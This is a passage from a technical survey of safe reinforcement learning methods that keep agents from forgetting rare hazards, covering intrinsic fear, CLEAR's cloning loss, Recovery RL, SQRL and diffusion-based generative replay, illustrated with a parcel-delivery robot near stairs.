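1. When an episode ends in catastrophe, the program puts the last $k_r$ states in a danger buffer and the earlier ones in a safe buffer.
2. After every turn, the fear model trains on a batch drawn half from each buffer, with the label 1 for danger and 0 for safety.
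3. The DQN agent trains on its ordinary replay buffer, but with a penalty in the target:

$$y=r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-\lambda F(s')$$

The formula leaves out the discount factor. A transition into a catastrophe has the target $r-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the fear factor. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$ rises to a preset value early in training and then stays there. The danger buffer never discards anything, which is practical because catastrophes are rare. Because half of each batch is dangerous, $F$ overstates the true probability, so it works better as a warning signal than as a measure of risk.

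Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much the penalty can reduce the reward an agent earns. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of its time in danger states. The penalty then lowers that policy's average reward by at most $\lambda\epsilon$. The policy that is best under the penalty has a penalized reward at least as high, and its real reward is no lower than its penalized reward. Its real average reward is therefore within $\lambda\epsilon$ of the best possible.

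With $\lambda=0.5$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. But the Adventure Seeker experiments used $\lambda=40$, where the bound allows the agent to lose all its reward once $\epsilon$ reaches 2.5%. For a robot whose only lift is next to the staircase, $\epsilon$ could easily be higher. The fear model takes only the state as input, so it penalizes careful driving past the stairs as much as reckless driving. A cost critic can distinguish the two because it also takes the action as input. The theorem limits lost reward rather than the number of catastrophes, and it assumes an accurate fear model, although a second theorem covers errors in the model.

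### What intrinsic fear achieved

In Adventure Seeker, with a fear radius of 5, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. Intrinsic fear also far outperformed plain DQN on Cart-Pole, where the agent must balance a pole on a moving cart. With a short fear radius, some Cart-Pole agents survived for millions of steps while others had many catastrophes. In the unsuccessful runs, the fear model predicted danger only in the last five moves, too late to save the pole. In the successful runs, it often output values between 0.1 and 0.5, which distinguished mild danger from certain failure. Lipton and colleagues settled on a radius of 20.

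Lipton and colleagues also tested intrinsic fear on three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe and using a radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5. In Asteroids, the agent with intrinsic fear scored higher than DQN and lost fewer lives. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, DQN never scored within the time allowed, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned to cross. In Seaquest, the agent with intrinsic fear scored much higher than DQN but lost lives at about the same rate. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it may have found policies that trade lives for points. A fixed penalty allows this trade whenever the points are worth more than the penalty. In principle, a constrained algorithm would have raised the penalty until the rate of lost lives met its limit.

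Hsu, Huang and Ha (2021) also got mixed results with intrinsic fear in a later comparison, *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning*. On a navigation task with fixed traps, intrinsic fear had the fewest failures during training of the nine algorithms they tabulated, but also the lowest reward. Where the traps moved, it had 70% as many failures as the worst algorithm, while most of the safe-learning methods had less than 20% as many. They attribute the low reward to intrinsic fear's labels, which treat every state shortly before a failure as if it always led to failure. On these tasks they ran intrinsic fear on DQN and the other methods on PPO or similar on-policy algorithms, so part of the difference may come from the underlying algorithm.

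### A penalty that never stops

*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) presents another fear-based method, which needs only a few stored examples. The agent walks in a simulated 3D world where a fatal step ends the episode without any penalty. A memory network learns from 38 short image sequences that show an approach to the fatal area and 38 that don't. During training, the agent loses reward whenever its last three observations resemble the dangerous sequences closely enough. Someone else can collect these examples, so the agent doesn't have to die first.

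Episodes were capped at 150 steps and averaged 115 with plain PPO, compared with 129, 135 and 108 with low, medium and high penalty thresholds. Longer episodes suggest fewer deaths, but the gain is modest, and the reward for reaching the goal stayed close to zero at every threshold. The agents may have learned to avoid danger, but they didn't learn the task. The experiment used only one environment, so it provides no evidence about forgetting.

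The most useful result for a designer comes from an earlier version that failed. It compared single images instead of sequences, and it reduced the average episode to 61 steps. Because it always gave at least a small penalty, the agent did best by walking into the danger to end the episode early. Intrinsic fear could have the same problem. With $\lambda=40$ and a fear model that outputs 0.1 in an ordinary corridor, each step carries a penalty of 4, so ten steps are penalized as much as one fall. If corridor rewards are small, the robot can limit its total penalty by driving down the stairs. A fear signal therefore has to be zero or very close to zero in ordinary states.

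### Why oversampling catastrophes failed

Lipton and colleagues also tried the simplest remedy, keeping DQN's ordinary targets and drawing catastrophic states more often, but it did not improve on plain DQN. They conclude that "the notion of a danger zone is necessary here". This negative result is important because much of the case for replaying violations is a case for doing exactly this, raising the hazard share without changing the loss.

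The layout of the hill supports that explanation. At position 0.995, one step from the edge, an agent falls 69% of the time if it moves right and 7% if it moves left. Replaying the final step can teach the agent to turn back there. But an agent that turned back only at that point would stay near the edge and soon fall anyway. It has to turn back earlier, and the critic learns this only if the batches also contain earlier steps. The racing experiment in *Event Tables for Efficient Experience Replay* replayed whole excursions from the track, and its success fits this explanation.

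There are other possible explanations for why intrinsic fear worked and oversampling catastrophes didn't. Intrinsic fear subtracts up to 40 per step in a game where the reward per step is at most 1, whereas falling in the original game only ends the episode. Lipton and colleagues don't say whether the agent that oversampled catastrophes received a similar penalty. If it didn't, the size of the penalty may explain the difference. The fear model is also a separate network trained on fixed labels, whereas DQN's targets depend on its own earlier predictions. A fairer test would give both agents the same penalty and replay the same number of steps before each catastrophe. Lipton and colleagues mention the failed attempt only briefly and don't give figures or the share of catastrophic states in the batches.

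The finding is therefore a good reason not to replay only the final steps, but it doesn't show that a hazard buffer would fail if it stored the whole approach to each violation.

Intrinsic fear doesn't stop the DQN agent itself from forgetting, either. The penalty applies only to transitions in the ordinary replay buffer, and after a long safe period none of these lie near the danger. The method preserves the fear model instead. When the policy drifts back towards the edge, the agent receives penalties in the danger zone, so it can correct its course before it falls. In the hospital, this would help the parcel robot only if its fear model recognized the new staircase in time.

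### CLEAR

Agents can successfully preserve skills by copying their past behaviour. The best-known example in reinforcement learning is CLEAR, which *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) introduced for agents that learn tasks in sequence without being told when the task changes. Usually, half of CLEAR's training data is new and half comes from a replay buffer. It learns from the replayed half in two ways.

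The first is an ordinary policy update, with a correction because an older policy $\mu$ produced the data. The algorithm multiplies each update by

$$\rho=\min\!\Big(\bar\rho,\ \frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}\Big),$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\bar\rho$ is a cap. This also differs from the correction for a high hazard share, which deals with how often the algorithm draws a record.

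The other is cloning. The buffer stores the probability that the old policy gave to every available action, and a cloning loss penalizes the current policy for moving away from those probabilities:

$$L_{\text{clone}}=\sum_a \mu(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}$$

A similar loss keeps the predicted value of each state close to the stored one.

Rolnick and colleagues trained agents on three tasks in a 3D environment, switching between them in a repeating cycle. The table gives the average reward over all of training.

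| Method | Exploring for objects | Collecting in rooms | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 29.2 | 8.8 | 19.9 |
| One network, no replay | 18.0 | 5.0 | 10.9 |
| CLEAR without cloning | 28.7 | 7.8 | 16.6 |
| CLEAR | 31.4 | 8.0 | 18.1 |

Replay with the correction accounts for most of the gain, and cloning adds a little on every task, but none of these tasks had a safety cost. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) notes that the protection such methods offer depends on what the stored experience preserves, and a hazard buffer preserves mistakes.

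### A calculation: CLEAR replays a fall

The following calculation is a derivation, not an experimental result. Suppose the robot chooses among a few actions, such as driving on, turning and braking. Early in training, its policy drove over the top stair with probability 0.2, and one of those falls is in the buffer. The current policy does so with probability 0.0001.

The correction weight is $0.0001/0.2=0.0005$, so it takes 2,000 replays of this fall to equal one penalty at full strength. The weight should be this small because the correction makes the average replayed update match what the current policy would experience, and that policy hardly ever drives over the stair. If the policy drifts back toward doing so, the weight grows, reaching 0.1 at a probability of 0.02.

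Meanwhile, the cloning loss pulls the probability back towards 0.2. To compare the two effects, consider the score that the network gives to the action before converting all its scores into probabilities. Let $A$ be the action's advantage, meaning how much better its outcome is than the average for that state. For a fall, $A$ is negative. Rolnick and colleagues gave the policy update a weight of 1 and policy cloning a weight of 0.01. Leaving aside the learning rate, each replay of the fall changes the score by

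$$\underbrace{0.01\,(\mu-\pi)}_{\text{cloning}}\;-\;\underbrace{\frac{\pi}{\mu}\,|A|\,(1-\pi)}_{\text{penalty}}.$$

With $|A|=1$, cloning raises the score by about 0.002 and the penalty lowers it by about 0.0005, so replaying the fall makes the robot more likely to repeat it. The probability of repeating it rises until the two effects balance.

The balance between the two effects depends on the size of the penalty and on what else the buffer contains. An ordinary buffer also holds visits to the top stair in which the old policy braked or turned. These records contain the same old probabilities, including 0.2 for driving on, so they add to the cloning without adding a penalty. The table gives the probability of driving over the stair when the two effects balance.

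| Size of the disadvantage, $\lvert A\rvert$ | Buffer holds only the falls | Buffer holds all visits to the stair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.004% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| 0 | 20% | 20% |

With a large penalty, the harm is small. At 0.04%, the robot would fall about once in 2,500 visits to the top stair, compared with once in 10,000 before. But if $\lambda$ has fallen to zero in the warehouse and falling barely reduces the robot's reward, the penalty almost vanishes while cloning continues, and the policy returns to its early-training behaviour. A larger cloning weight also increases the harm, and Rolnick and colleagues made little effort to tune theirs.

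The calculation covers only one state. It leaves out new experience, weights shared with other states, and the small term that encourages random exploration. Any of these could change the result.

Most of a hazard buffer's contents come from the policies that made the most mistakes, so Rolnick and colleagues' argument that cloning does less harm over time doesn't hold for it. They argue that better and better policies make up a growing share of the replayed experience, which is reasonable for their buffers because those sampled all past experience uniformly.

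### Is there a test of this?

A direct test of the calculation would run CLEAR on stored violations with and without cloning and count new violations. Rolnick and colleagues measured only reward, so their experiments can't settle the matter. In tests by Coursey and colleagues, a CLEAR-style baseline forgot less than safe-learning methods but accumulated more cost. That result is compatible with the calculation but doesn't show that cloning caused the extra cost.

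The evidence that copying unsafe data produces unsafe behaviour is clearer when agents learn from a fixed dataset. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compared policies that copied all the recorded behaviour with policies that copied only the episodes that met the constraints. Copying everything failed on safety, while copying only safe episodes met most of the safety requirements but earned less reward. In *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, policies that copied only safe episodes had an average cost of 0.39 on five robot tasks, where 1 is the limit, and a reward score of 71. The paper's own method also learned from the unsafe episodes, and scored 83 with a cost of 0.72. Its network is trained with the reward and cost of each recorded sequence as inputs, and is then given a low target cost when it acts.

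Unsafe records are therefore useful if the network also learns that they were unsafe, but CLEAR's cloning loss does not provide that information. However, these agents learned from scratch by copying the data, while CLEAR applies cloning with a small weight to a policy that has already learned to avoid the hazard, so the effect should be weaker in CLEAR.

### Cloning only what is worth repeating

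Switching cloning off only for violations isn't enough, as the second column of the table shows. When the early robot stood at the top stair and happened to brake, the stored probabilities still included 0.2 for driving on, so cloning that safe record teaches the robot to take the risk again. A designer could switch cloning off for all early records made near a hazard. Or they could set the stored probability of the forbidden action to zero and scale up the others, so that the record teaches the robot to brake or turn. Both proposals follow from the derivation and need testing.

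The method of Hsu and colleagues stores recoveries instead of violations. It requires a graded cost, from 0 for a safe state to 1 for a failure, with values of 0.5 and above counting as danger. Whenever an action takes the agent from danger back to safety, the program stores the action with its reward and a short description of the state, and groups similar states into clusters. When the agent is next in danger, the program looks up the matching cluster. If the cluster contains the policy's proposed action, the agent carries it out. Otherwise the program substitutes the stored action with the highest reward.

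They tested this on six simulated tasks of navigation and object handling. Adding the buffer to TRPO, an on-policy algorithm related to PPO, reduced failures during training by 44% to 94% on every task. Adding it to PPO-Lagrangian reduced failures on five tasks but made no difference on the sixth, in which a robot hand had to turn a pen without dropping it. On the task with fixed traps, for example, PPO-Lagrangian's failures fell from 0.70 to 0.29, where 1 is the worst algorithm's total.

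These recoveries are stored in a lookup table, so later training can't overwrite them the way it overwrites network weights. They are also reasonable targets for a cloning loss, since they record what the agent should do. But storing them doesn't train the policy to stay out of danger, and the table has no entry for a hazard from which the agent never recovered. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that a single recovery step may not be enough in complex situations. A robot rolling quickly towards the stairs has to brake for several steps, and it may still be in danger after the first, in which case the program wouldn't store that step.

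### Critics trained on violations before the task begins

Another approach is to train a cost critic on violations first and then use it to restrict what the agent may do. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, divide the work between two policies. The task policy maximizes reward and ignores safety. A risk critic estimates the discounted probability of a future violation, with the target

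$$c+(1-c)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a').$$

If the critic rates the risk of the task policy's proposed action above a threshold, a recovery policy takes over and tries to minimize predicted risk. Both train beforehand on stored violations. These records need not show how to do the new task, so they could come from other tasks in the same environment. In the experiments, however, they came from simple programs or demonstrations that steered the robot towards violations.

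Recovery RL keeps violations in the buffer throughout later training and replays them to the critic and recovery policy, but the task policy never trains on them.

When the recovery policy overrides an action, the task policy's buffer records the proposed action with the outcome of the executed one. The task policy then learns that proposing to drive over the stairs only gets the robot steered away. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task. The risk critic instead trains on the executed action, because it has to learn what each action does.

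Thananjeyan and colleagues compared methods by their ratio of successes to violations. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method's in six simulated environments, and 3 times higher when a surgical research robot had to avoid obstacles using camera images. Most of the competing safe-learning methods used the same pretrained critic, so the gain comes mainly from the separate recovery policy. But pretraining was essential on a task that required lifting one block without toppling others. Recovery RL worked well there with 1,000 stored transitions instead of the usual 20,000, but did significantly worse with fewer than 1,000.

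On the same task, the critic and recovery policy did only somewhat worse when they stopped learning after pretraining. This suggests that freezing the critic is a simple defence against forgetting. A frozen critic keeps what it learned in the office however long the agent works in the warehouse, but it can't learn anything new about the hospital.

In SQRL, the method of Srinivasan and colleagues, the agent first practises where failures do little harm and trains its critic there. On the new task, the published algorithm updates the policy but not the critic, and the agent picks only actions whose predicted probability of failure is below a threshold, or the least risky action if none qualifies. A simulated four-legged robot practised at 0.3 metres per second and then learned to run at 0.4. While learning to run faster, it fell in about 5% of attempts, roughly a third as often as a robot trained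 with ordinary SAC. When a robot hand had to turn a cube further than it had practised, SQRL dropped the cube least often but did the task less well than SAC.

To limit pessimism, Srinivasan and colleagues train the critic mostly on recent episodes in which it was already screening the agent's actions. That works while the agent can keep practising. A robot in the warehouse can't collect new episodes near stairs, so it has to rely on old records or a frozen critic.

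Every policy the agent tries on the new task provably stays within the risk threshold if the critic is exact, a safe action always exists, and the practice data cover every state and action that comes up later. The last assumption fails if a hospital staircase looks different from the office one.

### Which labels survive a change of task

*Lifelong Robotic Reinforcement Learning by Retaining Experiences* (2021) reuses a robot's old data by replacing the recorded rewards with those of the new task. A designer can replace recorded costs the same way if the safety rule is a program that takes the recorded states and action as input. If the hospital later forbids driving within a metre of a bed, the program can search the old data for steps that now count as violations. This works only if the buffer kept those steps. A hazard buffer that kept only staircase falls would have discarded them as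 safe, which is another reason to keep a sample of ordinary driving.

Recomputing costs doesn't help when the dynamics change, meaning that the same action in the same state now has a different result.

| Stored item | If the safety rule changes | If the dynamics change |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Recompute it | Describes an outcome that may no longer occur |
| Next state | Still correct | May be wrong |
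| Danger label | Recompute it from the new costs | May cover too few or too many steps |
| Recovery action | Check it against the new rule | May no longer work |
| Old action probabilities | May favour something now forbidden | May favour something that no longer works |

The direction of the change determines which records become dangerous to rely on. If polished floors double the robot's braking distance, its old falls are still good evidence, because an action that sent it down the stairs on a rough floor will almost certainly do so on a slippery one. But the safe records, in which it braked half a metre from the edge and stopped in time, are now misleading. If the robot instead gets better brakes, the safe records remain valid and some of the recorded falls overstate the danger.

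*Lifelong Robotic Reinforcement Learning by Retaining Experiences* filters old data before reusing it, since the dynamics may differ between tasks. A hazard buffer should filter safe records more strictly than violations, because a robot that wrongly trusts an old near miss can fall down the stairs, while one that wrongly trusts an old fall usually just takes a detour. Some changes are mild enough to need no filter. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested SQRL on the four-legged robot with more friction under its feet than it had during practice, and report that the method still worked.

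## Generating hazards instead of storing them

A designer can train a generator on old transitions and replay its output instead of storing the transitions themselves. Researchers call this generative replay. A generator is a neural network that produces artificial data resembling its training data. It stays the same size however long the agent works, and it can produce any number of different examples, which would help a robot with only 50 recorded falls. But like the cost critic, the generator can forget the staircase, because it is a neural network too.

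### Deep generative replay

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, developed the method for classifying images. They pair a generator $G$ with a solver $S$, the network that does the actual task. For each new task $i$, training works as follows:

1. The old generator produces artificial inputs resembling those of all earlier tasks.
2. The old solver labels them.
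3. A new solver trains on a mixture of these examples and real data from the new task.
4. A new generator trains on the same mixture of inputs, and the program then discards the real data.

With a fraction $r$ of real data and an error measure $\ell$, the new solver's loss is

$$r\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_i}\big[\ell(S_i(x),y)\big]+(1-r)\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim G_{i-1}}\big[\ell(S_i(x'),S_{i-1}(x'))\big].$$

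In a preliminary test, one solver learned to read handwritten digits from real images, and each of four successors learned only from the generator and solver before it. Accuracy fell from 98.81% to 98.56%. In a harder test, where the network learned two digits at a time, generative replay performed nearly as well as replaying real images. It lost some performance on photographs of house numbers. Shin and colleagues name the quality of the generator as the method's main limitation.

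However, average accuracy barely reflects performance on rare cases. If a category made up 0.1% of the images, a solver that got all of them wrong would lose only 0.1 percentage points, less than half of the 0.25 points lost in the preliminary test. A generator could stop producing the robot's falls without anyone noticing from the average score.

### Diffusion models and past tasks

More recent methods use diffusion models. During training, the program adds random noise $\epsilon$ to a real example, and the network $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to predict that noise from the noisy version $x^t$ by reducing

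$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x^t,t)\big\|^2,$$

where $t$ indicates how much noise the example contains. To generate something new, the program starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in many small steps. The loss is an average over the training data. If falls make up 0.1% of the data, the network can model them badly with hardly any effect on it.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Offline Reinforcement Learning via Diffusion-based Dual Generative Replay*, apply the idea to agents that learn a series of tasks from fixed datasets. Their method, CuGRO, has one diffusion model for states and another for actions. To replay the office, the program requests an office state $\hat s$ and a matching action $\hat a$, and the old critic supplies the value to preserve. The new critic then trains on the current task with an added penalty for each old task $k$:

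$$\big(Q^{k}_{\text{new}}(\hat s,\hat a)-Q^{k}_{\text{old}}(\hat s,\hat a)\big)^2$$

The table compares several sources of replayed states, with ten runs for each. The tasks are to run at different set speeds and to handle objects with a robot arm.

| Replayed states | Running, average return | Robot arm, success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real data | −19.05 | 1.00 |
| Diffusion model | −19.23 | 1.00 |
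| Random noise | −83.94 | 0.68 |
| GAN (older type of generator) | −104.02 | 0.34 |
| VAE (older type of generator) | −100.04 | 0.20 |
| None | −113.38 | 0.24 |

The diffusion model did about as well as real data, while the older generators did worse than random noise. This is good evidence that diffusion models can preserve ordinary skills, but Liu and colleagues measured only reward and task success, so it isn't evidence about safety constraints.

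Chen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Continual Reinforcement Learning via Diffusion-based Trajectory Replay*, use a diffusion model to generate whole sequences of states and actions. After their agent learns a task, they select the best trajectories from near the end of training. They train the diffusion model on these and on trajectories it generates for earlier tasks, then train a long-term policy to imitate all of them. After ten robot-arm tasks, the average success rate was 81.2%, compared with 7.8% for plain sequential training and 32.3% for an earlier method that generated single observations with a GAN. A method that reserves part of the network for each task reached 80.8%.

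This design excludes hazards on purpose. The robot's generator would learn successful deliveries and no falls, so it couldn't give a cost critic any targets of 1. Copying only successes also avoids cloning early mistakes, but ranking trajectories by reward alone can favor risky ones. A delivery that took the shortcut past the stairs and happened not to end in a fall earns more reward than one that took the long route, so the program would select it. A designer would have to rank trajectories by risk as well.

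Chen and colleagues also replay some tasks more than others. A task's priority depends partly on how much its success rate drops when the program adds random noise to the agent's actions. For a safety constraint, one could instead measure how much the cost rises, though nobody seems to have tried this. Driving near stairs would then get a higher priority than driving in an open hall.

### Training on its own output

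In all three methods, each new generator learns about old tasks from the previous generator's samples, so any hazards missing from those samples are also missing from the new generator's training data.

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose hazards make up 10% of the first task's data and never occur in later tasks. The old generator supplies half of each new training set and produces hazards at 90% of the rate in the data it was trained on. Each round therefore multiplies the hazard share by $0.5\times0.9=0.45$. The table adds two variations, one with a perfect generator and one in which the program can request samples of the first task separately.

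| Rounds of retraining | Half generated, 90% reproduced | Half generated, perfect generator | Within first-task samples, 90% reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 4.5% | 5% | 9% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 7.3% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 6.6% |

Most of the loss comes from mixing in new data, since even a perfect generator ends up at 0.6%. CuGRO and the trajectory method of Chen and colleagues can largely avoid this loss because they specify which task the generator reproduces. The program can then draw a fixed number of office samples in every round, so only the generator's errors accumulate.

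A steady 90% is optimistic for very rare hazards, though. If falls make up 0.1% of the office samples and each round draws 1,000 of them, there is a 37% chance that a round contains no falls, which leaves the next generator no examples of falls to learn from. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) formalizes this with a model in which each generation depends on the past only through the latest dataset.

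Models trained on their own output gradually get worse, a problem known as model collapse. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) describes two causes that earlier researchers had identified. A finite sample tends to miss low-probability data, and a network may not be flexible enough to match the true distribution. Those researchers also proved that repeatedly resampling a bell curve makes it more and more peaked. This affects rare events far more than common ones. When the variance of a bell curve halves, the probability of exceeding the original three-standard-deviation mark drops from 0.13% to 0.0011%, more than a hundredfold.

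How badly diffusion models handle rare events when they train on real data is less clear. Liu, Zhu and colleagues, in *Learning to Simulate from Heavy-Tailed Distribution via Diffusion Model*, find that standard diffusion models systematically fail to capture extreme values. Zhao, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Diachronic Sample Integration*, point to training objectives that favour typical samples and leave rare ones vulnerable to optimization noise. But *Deterministic diffusion models for Lagrangian turbulence* (2025) reports that diffusion models reproduced rare, intermittent events in turbulent flow with high statistical fidelity. So a diffusion model can learn rare events in at least some settings, but this doesn't show that it would keep them through several rounds of training on its own samples.

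Retraining can also damage the generation process. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that a diffusion model's denoising steps drift as it learns one task after another. To counter this, the paper uses generative distillation, which trains the new model to match the old one's noise predictions at every step instead of learning only from finished samples.

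The simplest remedy for collapse is to keep some real data. *Technohybridism* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Gerstgrasser and colleagues that models avoid collapse when generated data accumulate alongside the real data instead of replacing them. Otani (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Latent Replay*, stored compressed versions of old examples for an image generator and found that choosing them at random worked better than choosing by similarity. One could also freeze the office generator and train a separate one for each later job. A frozen generator can't forget, but the total size of the generators grows with the number of jobs.

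### Retraining on a buffer without hazards

Wang, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritized Generative Replay*, use a generator for another purpose. Their agent learns a single task, and generated transitions supplement the real ones so that it learns from fewer interactions. The program repeats these steps:

1. The agent acts, and its real transitions go into a buffer with a million slots.
2. Every 10,000 steps, a diffusion model trains on that buffer, with a relevance score attached to each transition.
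3. The model generates transitions with high scores, which go into a second buffer of the same size.
4. The agent trains on batches of 256 transitions, half real and half generated.

The most effective score was curiosity, the error of a separate network that predicts the next state. On a task where a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk, the average return was 928 with curiosity, 727 with a generator that used no scores, and 497 with REDQ, an algorithm without a generator. The method still depends on real data. When Wang and colleagues increased the generated share of each batch to 87.5%, learning failed catastrophically.

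The generator here trains only on the real buffer, not on its own samples, so errors can't build up from round to round as they do in the illustration. But once eviction or dilution has removed the falls from its training batches, retraining makes the generator forget them. The generated half of the agent's batches then contains as few falls as the real half.

### The Hazard Compression study

A 2026 study, *Hazard Compression*, reports this failure in Prioritized Generative Replay. The study appears to be public only as two abstracts on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference. Both abstracts give the same figures, but neither includes the number of runs or the variation between runs, so the results are provisional.

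The study added a Lagrangian penalty for breaking a safety constraint and tracked the generator with a probe called DiffHz. The abstracts describe DiffHz as a measure of "hazard fidelity" without defining it. Its values are percentages, so it may be the share of generated transitions that are hazardous. DiffHz fell from 13.3% to 0.6% under the penalty. The study then added a rare-event memory that kept hazardous transitions available whenever the generator retrained. DiffHz recovered to 8.6%, and violations fell by 99.8% on a task where a simulated robot had to move without exceeding a speed limit.

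The agent's task never changed. The penalty made the agent break the limit less often, so violations disappeared from the buffer, and the generator stopped producing them after its next retraining. This is the feedback loop in which avoiding a hazard leads the agent back to it, with a generator added.

The most important result is the 99.8% drop in violations, which would reduce 1,000 violations to 2. It suggests that the lack of generated hazards had been making the agent less safe. The fall in DiffHz alone doesn't prove that, because an accurate model of an agent that has stopped speeding should produce little speeding. The recovery to 8.6% is also expected, since a generator that trains on more hazards will normally produce more of them.

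It is unclear from the abstracts whether the cost critic also trained directly on the rare-event memory. They include no comparison with an agent that replayed the same stored hazards without a generator. If that agent did equally well, the generator would add nothing to safety. It is also uncertain whether eviction or dilution caused the loss. Most of Wang and colleagues' experiments lasted 100,000 steps, so their million-slot buffer never had to discard anything in those runs. If *Hazard Compression* kept these settings, the hazards can't have left the buffer, and dilution must have caused the loss.

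The solution was to store real hazardous transitions in a buffer that feeds the generator, so this form of generative replay still requires storage.

### When the multiplier runs away

On another task in the study, DiffHz stayed high, so the generator apparently had not forgotten the hazards, but the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ kept growing. The abstracts attribute this to integral windup, a known problem in control engineering. The multiplier adds up every past excess of cost over the limit. If the agent can't reduce its cost yet, the sum becomes far too large and takes a long time to come down.

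For example, with the earlier step size of 10 and limit of 0.01, if the parcel robot's average cost stays at 0.21 for the first 500 rounds, $\lambda$ rises by 2 per round and reaches 1,000. Even if the robot then stops falling altogether, $\lambda$ decreases by only 0.1 per round and takes 9,600 rounds to get back to 40. During that time the robot may stand still.

A rare-event memory doesn't address this problem. The study used $\lambda$-warmup, which usually means introducing the multiplier gradually, and gradient clipping, which limits the size of each weight update. With these methods, the agent earned 99.6% of the reward it got without constraints, at 76% less cost. The abstracts don't report whether the remaining cost was within the limit.

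*SafeDreamer* (2023) instead addresses unstable multipliers with a PID controller, which sets $\lambda$ from the current excess and its rate of change as well as the accumulated sum. Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does The Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Models?*, trace the instability to the non-convex shape of the Lagrangian objective, so they change the objective.

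*Hazard Compression* proposes monitoring both quantities, treating a low DiffHz as a sign of forgetting and a diverging $\lambda$ as a sign of a control problem. This is sensible and takes little compute, but the abstracts describe only one task for each diagnosis. An agent that has never encountered a hazard would also have a low DiffHz. Comparing the generator's output with a set of known falls would be more informative.

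### Asking a generator for hazards

A diffusion model can accept a condition $y$, such as a score or a task number, and produce samples that fit it. At each denoising step, Wang and colleagues combine the noise predicted with the condition and the noise predicted without it:

$$\omega\,\epsilon_\theta(x^t,t,y)+(1-\omega)\,\epsilon_\theta(x^t,t,\varnothing)$$

A larger $\omega$ makes the samples follow the condition more closely. A designer could condition on high cost to generate falls directly.

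Their closest test conditioned the generator on high reward. On the walking task, the average return was 510, compared with 727 for the generator without conditions. They explain that high-reward transitions don't show the agent how to reach the rewarding states. Similarly, conditioning on high cost probably wouldn't show the agent how to avoid the costly states. The generator would produce the step over the top stair but not the approach, where the robot can still turn away.

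It would be better to condition on whether a violation follows within the next $H$ steps, the label that Ju and colleagues use for their unsafe buffer. Conditioning on the critic's predicted cost would also cover the approach to a violation, but a critic that has forgotten the stairs would predict a low cost for them, so the generator would not produce them. Curiosity is also unsuitable, because the outcome of a familiar fall is easy to predict and would score low. *Generative Data Mining with Longtail-Guided Diffusion* (Hayden, Ye and colleagues, 2025) steers a generator with a predictive model's uncertainty, which can flag rare or difficult cases. This might produce unfamiliar staircases, but the generator has the least data about them.

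A more controlled approach is to change the target distribution. *Robust Exploration through Generative Replay*, an ICML 2026 paper, finds that it is hard to get both exploration and plausible dynamics from existing conditional generators, and that implausible samples may make training unstable. It defines a target distribution tilted towards novelty and fine-tunes the diffusion model to sample from it instead of relying on guidance. The resulting agents explored more robustly on several control tasks.

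The same idea could apply to cost, although the paper doesn't test this. If $p(\tau)$ is the probability of generating a transition $\tau$, and $c(\tau)$ is its cost, a tilted distribution would be

$$p^*(\tau)\ \propto\ p(\tau)\,e^{\beta c(\tau)}.$$

With a cost of 1 for falls and 0 otherwise, $\beta=5.8$ makes each fall about 330 times as likely relative to a safe step. This would raise a generator's fall rate from 0.1% to about 25%. But if the generator has forgotten falls completely, $p(\tau)$ is zero for every fall, and the tilted probability is also zero for any $\beta$. Tilting and conditioning can therefore amplify hazards the generator still produces, but can't reliably restore forgotten ones.

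### Physically impossible hazards

A generated fall can be wrong in ways that a recorded one can't. It might show the robot tumbling on a flat floor, which would train the critic to predict a high cost in a harmless corridor. Making a dangerous step look safe is a worse error. For example, the generator might produce a step over the top stair followed by a state in which the robot is safely back on the landing, with a cost of 0. The critic's target for that step would then be close to 0.

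Even a moderate number of such errors could change the robot's behaviour. In the original example, the shortcut saved time worth 2 units and, at $\lambda=50$, carried an expected penalty of 2.5. If the critic learns about the edge only from generated data, and a quarter of the generated falls end safely, it predicts a cost of 0.75 instead of 1. The expected penalty drops to 1.875, which is less than the 2 units saved, so the robot takes the shortcut.

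Wang and colleagues used a simulator to check whether their generated transitions were plausible. For each of 10,000 transitions, they carried out the generated action from the generated state and compared the true next state and reward with the generated ones. The average errors were similar with and without conditioning. If only 0.1% of the samples are falls, however, about ten falls have little effect on the average, so a designer should check the generated falls separately. But a designer with a good simulator could use it to produce falls directly, and a learned dynamics model used in its place would have been trained on the same few falls as the generator.

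One way to reduce the problem is to generate only states and actions, as CuGRO does. The old critic provides the target for the new one, so replay doesn't depend on a generated next state. This keeps impossible outcomes from corrupting the new critic, although it can't be more accurate about the office than the old critic was.

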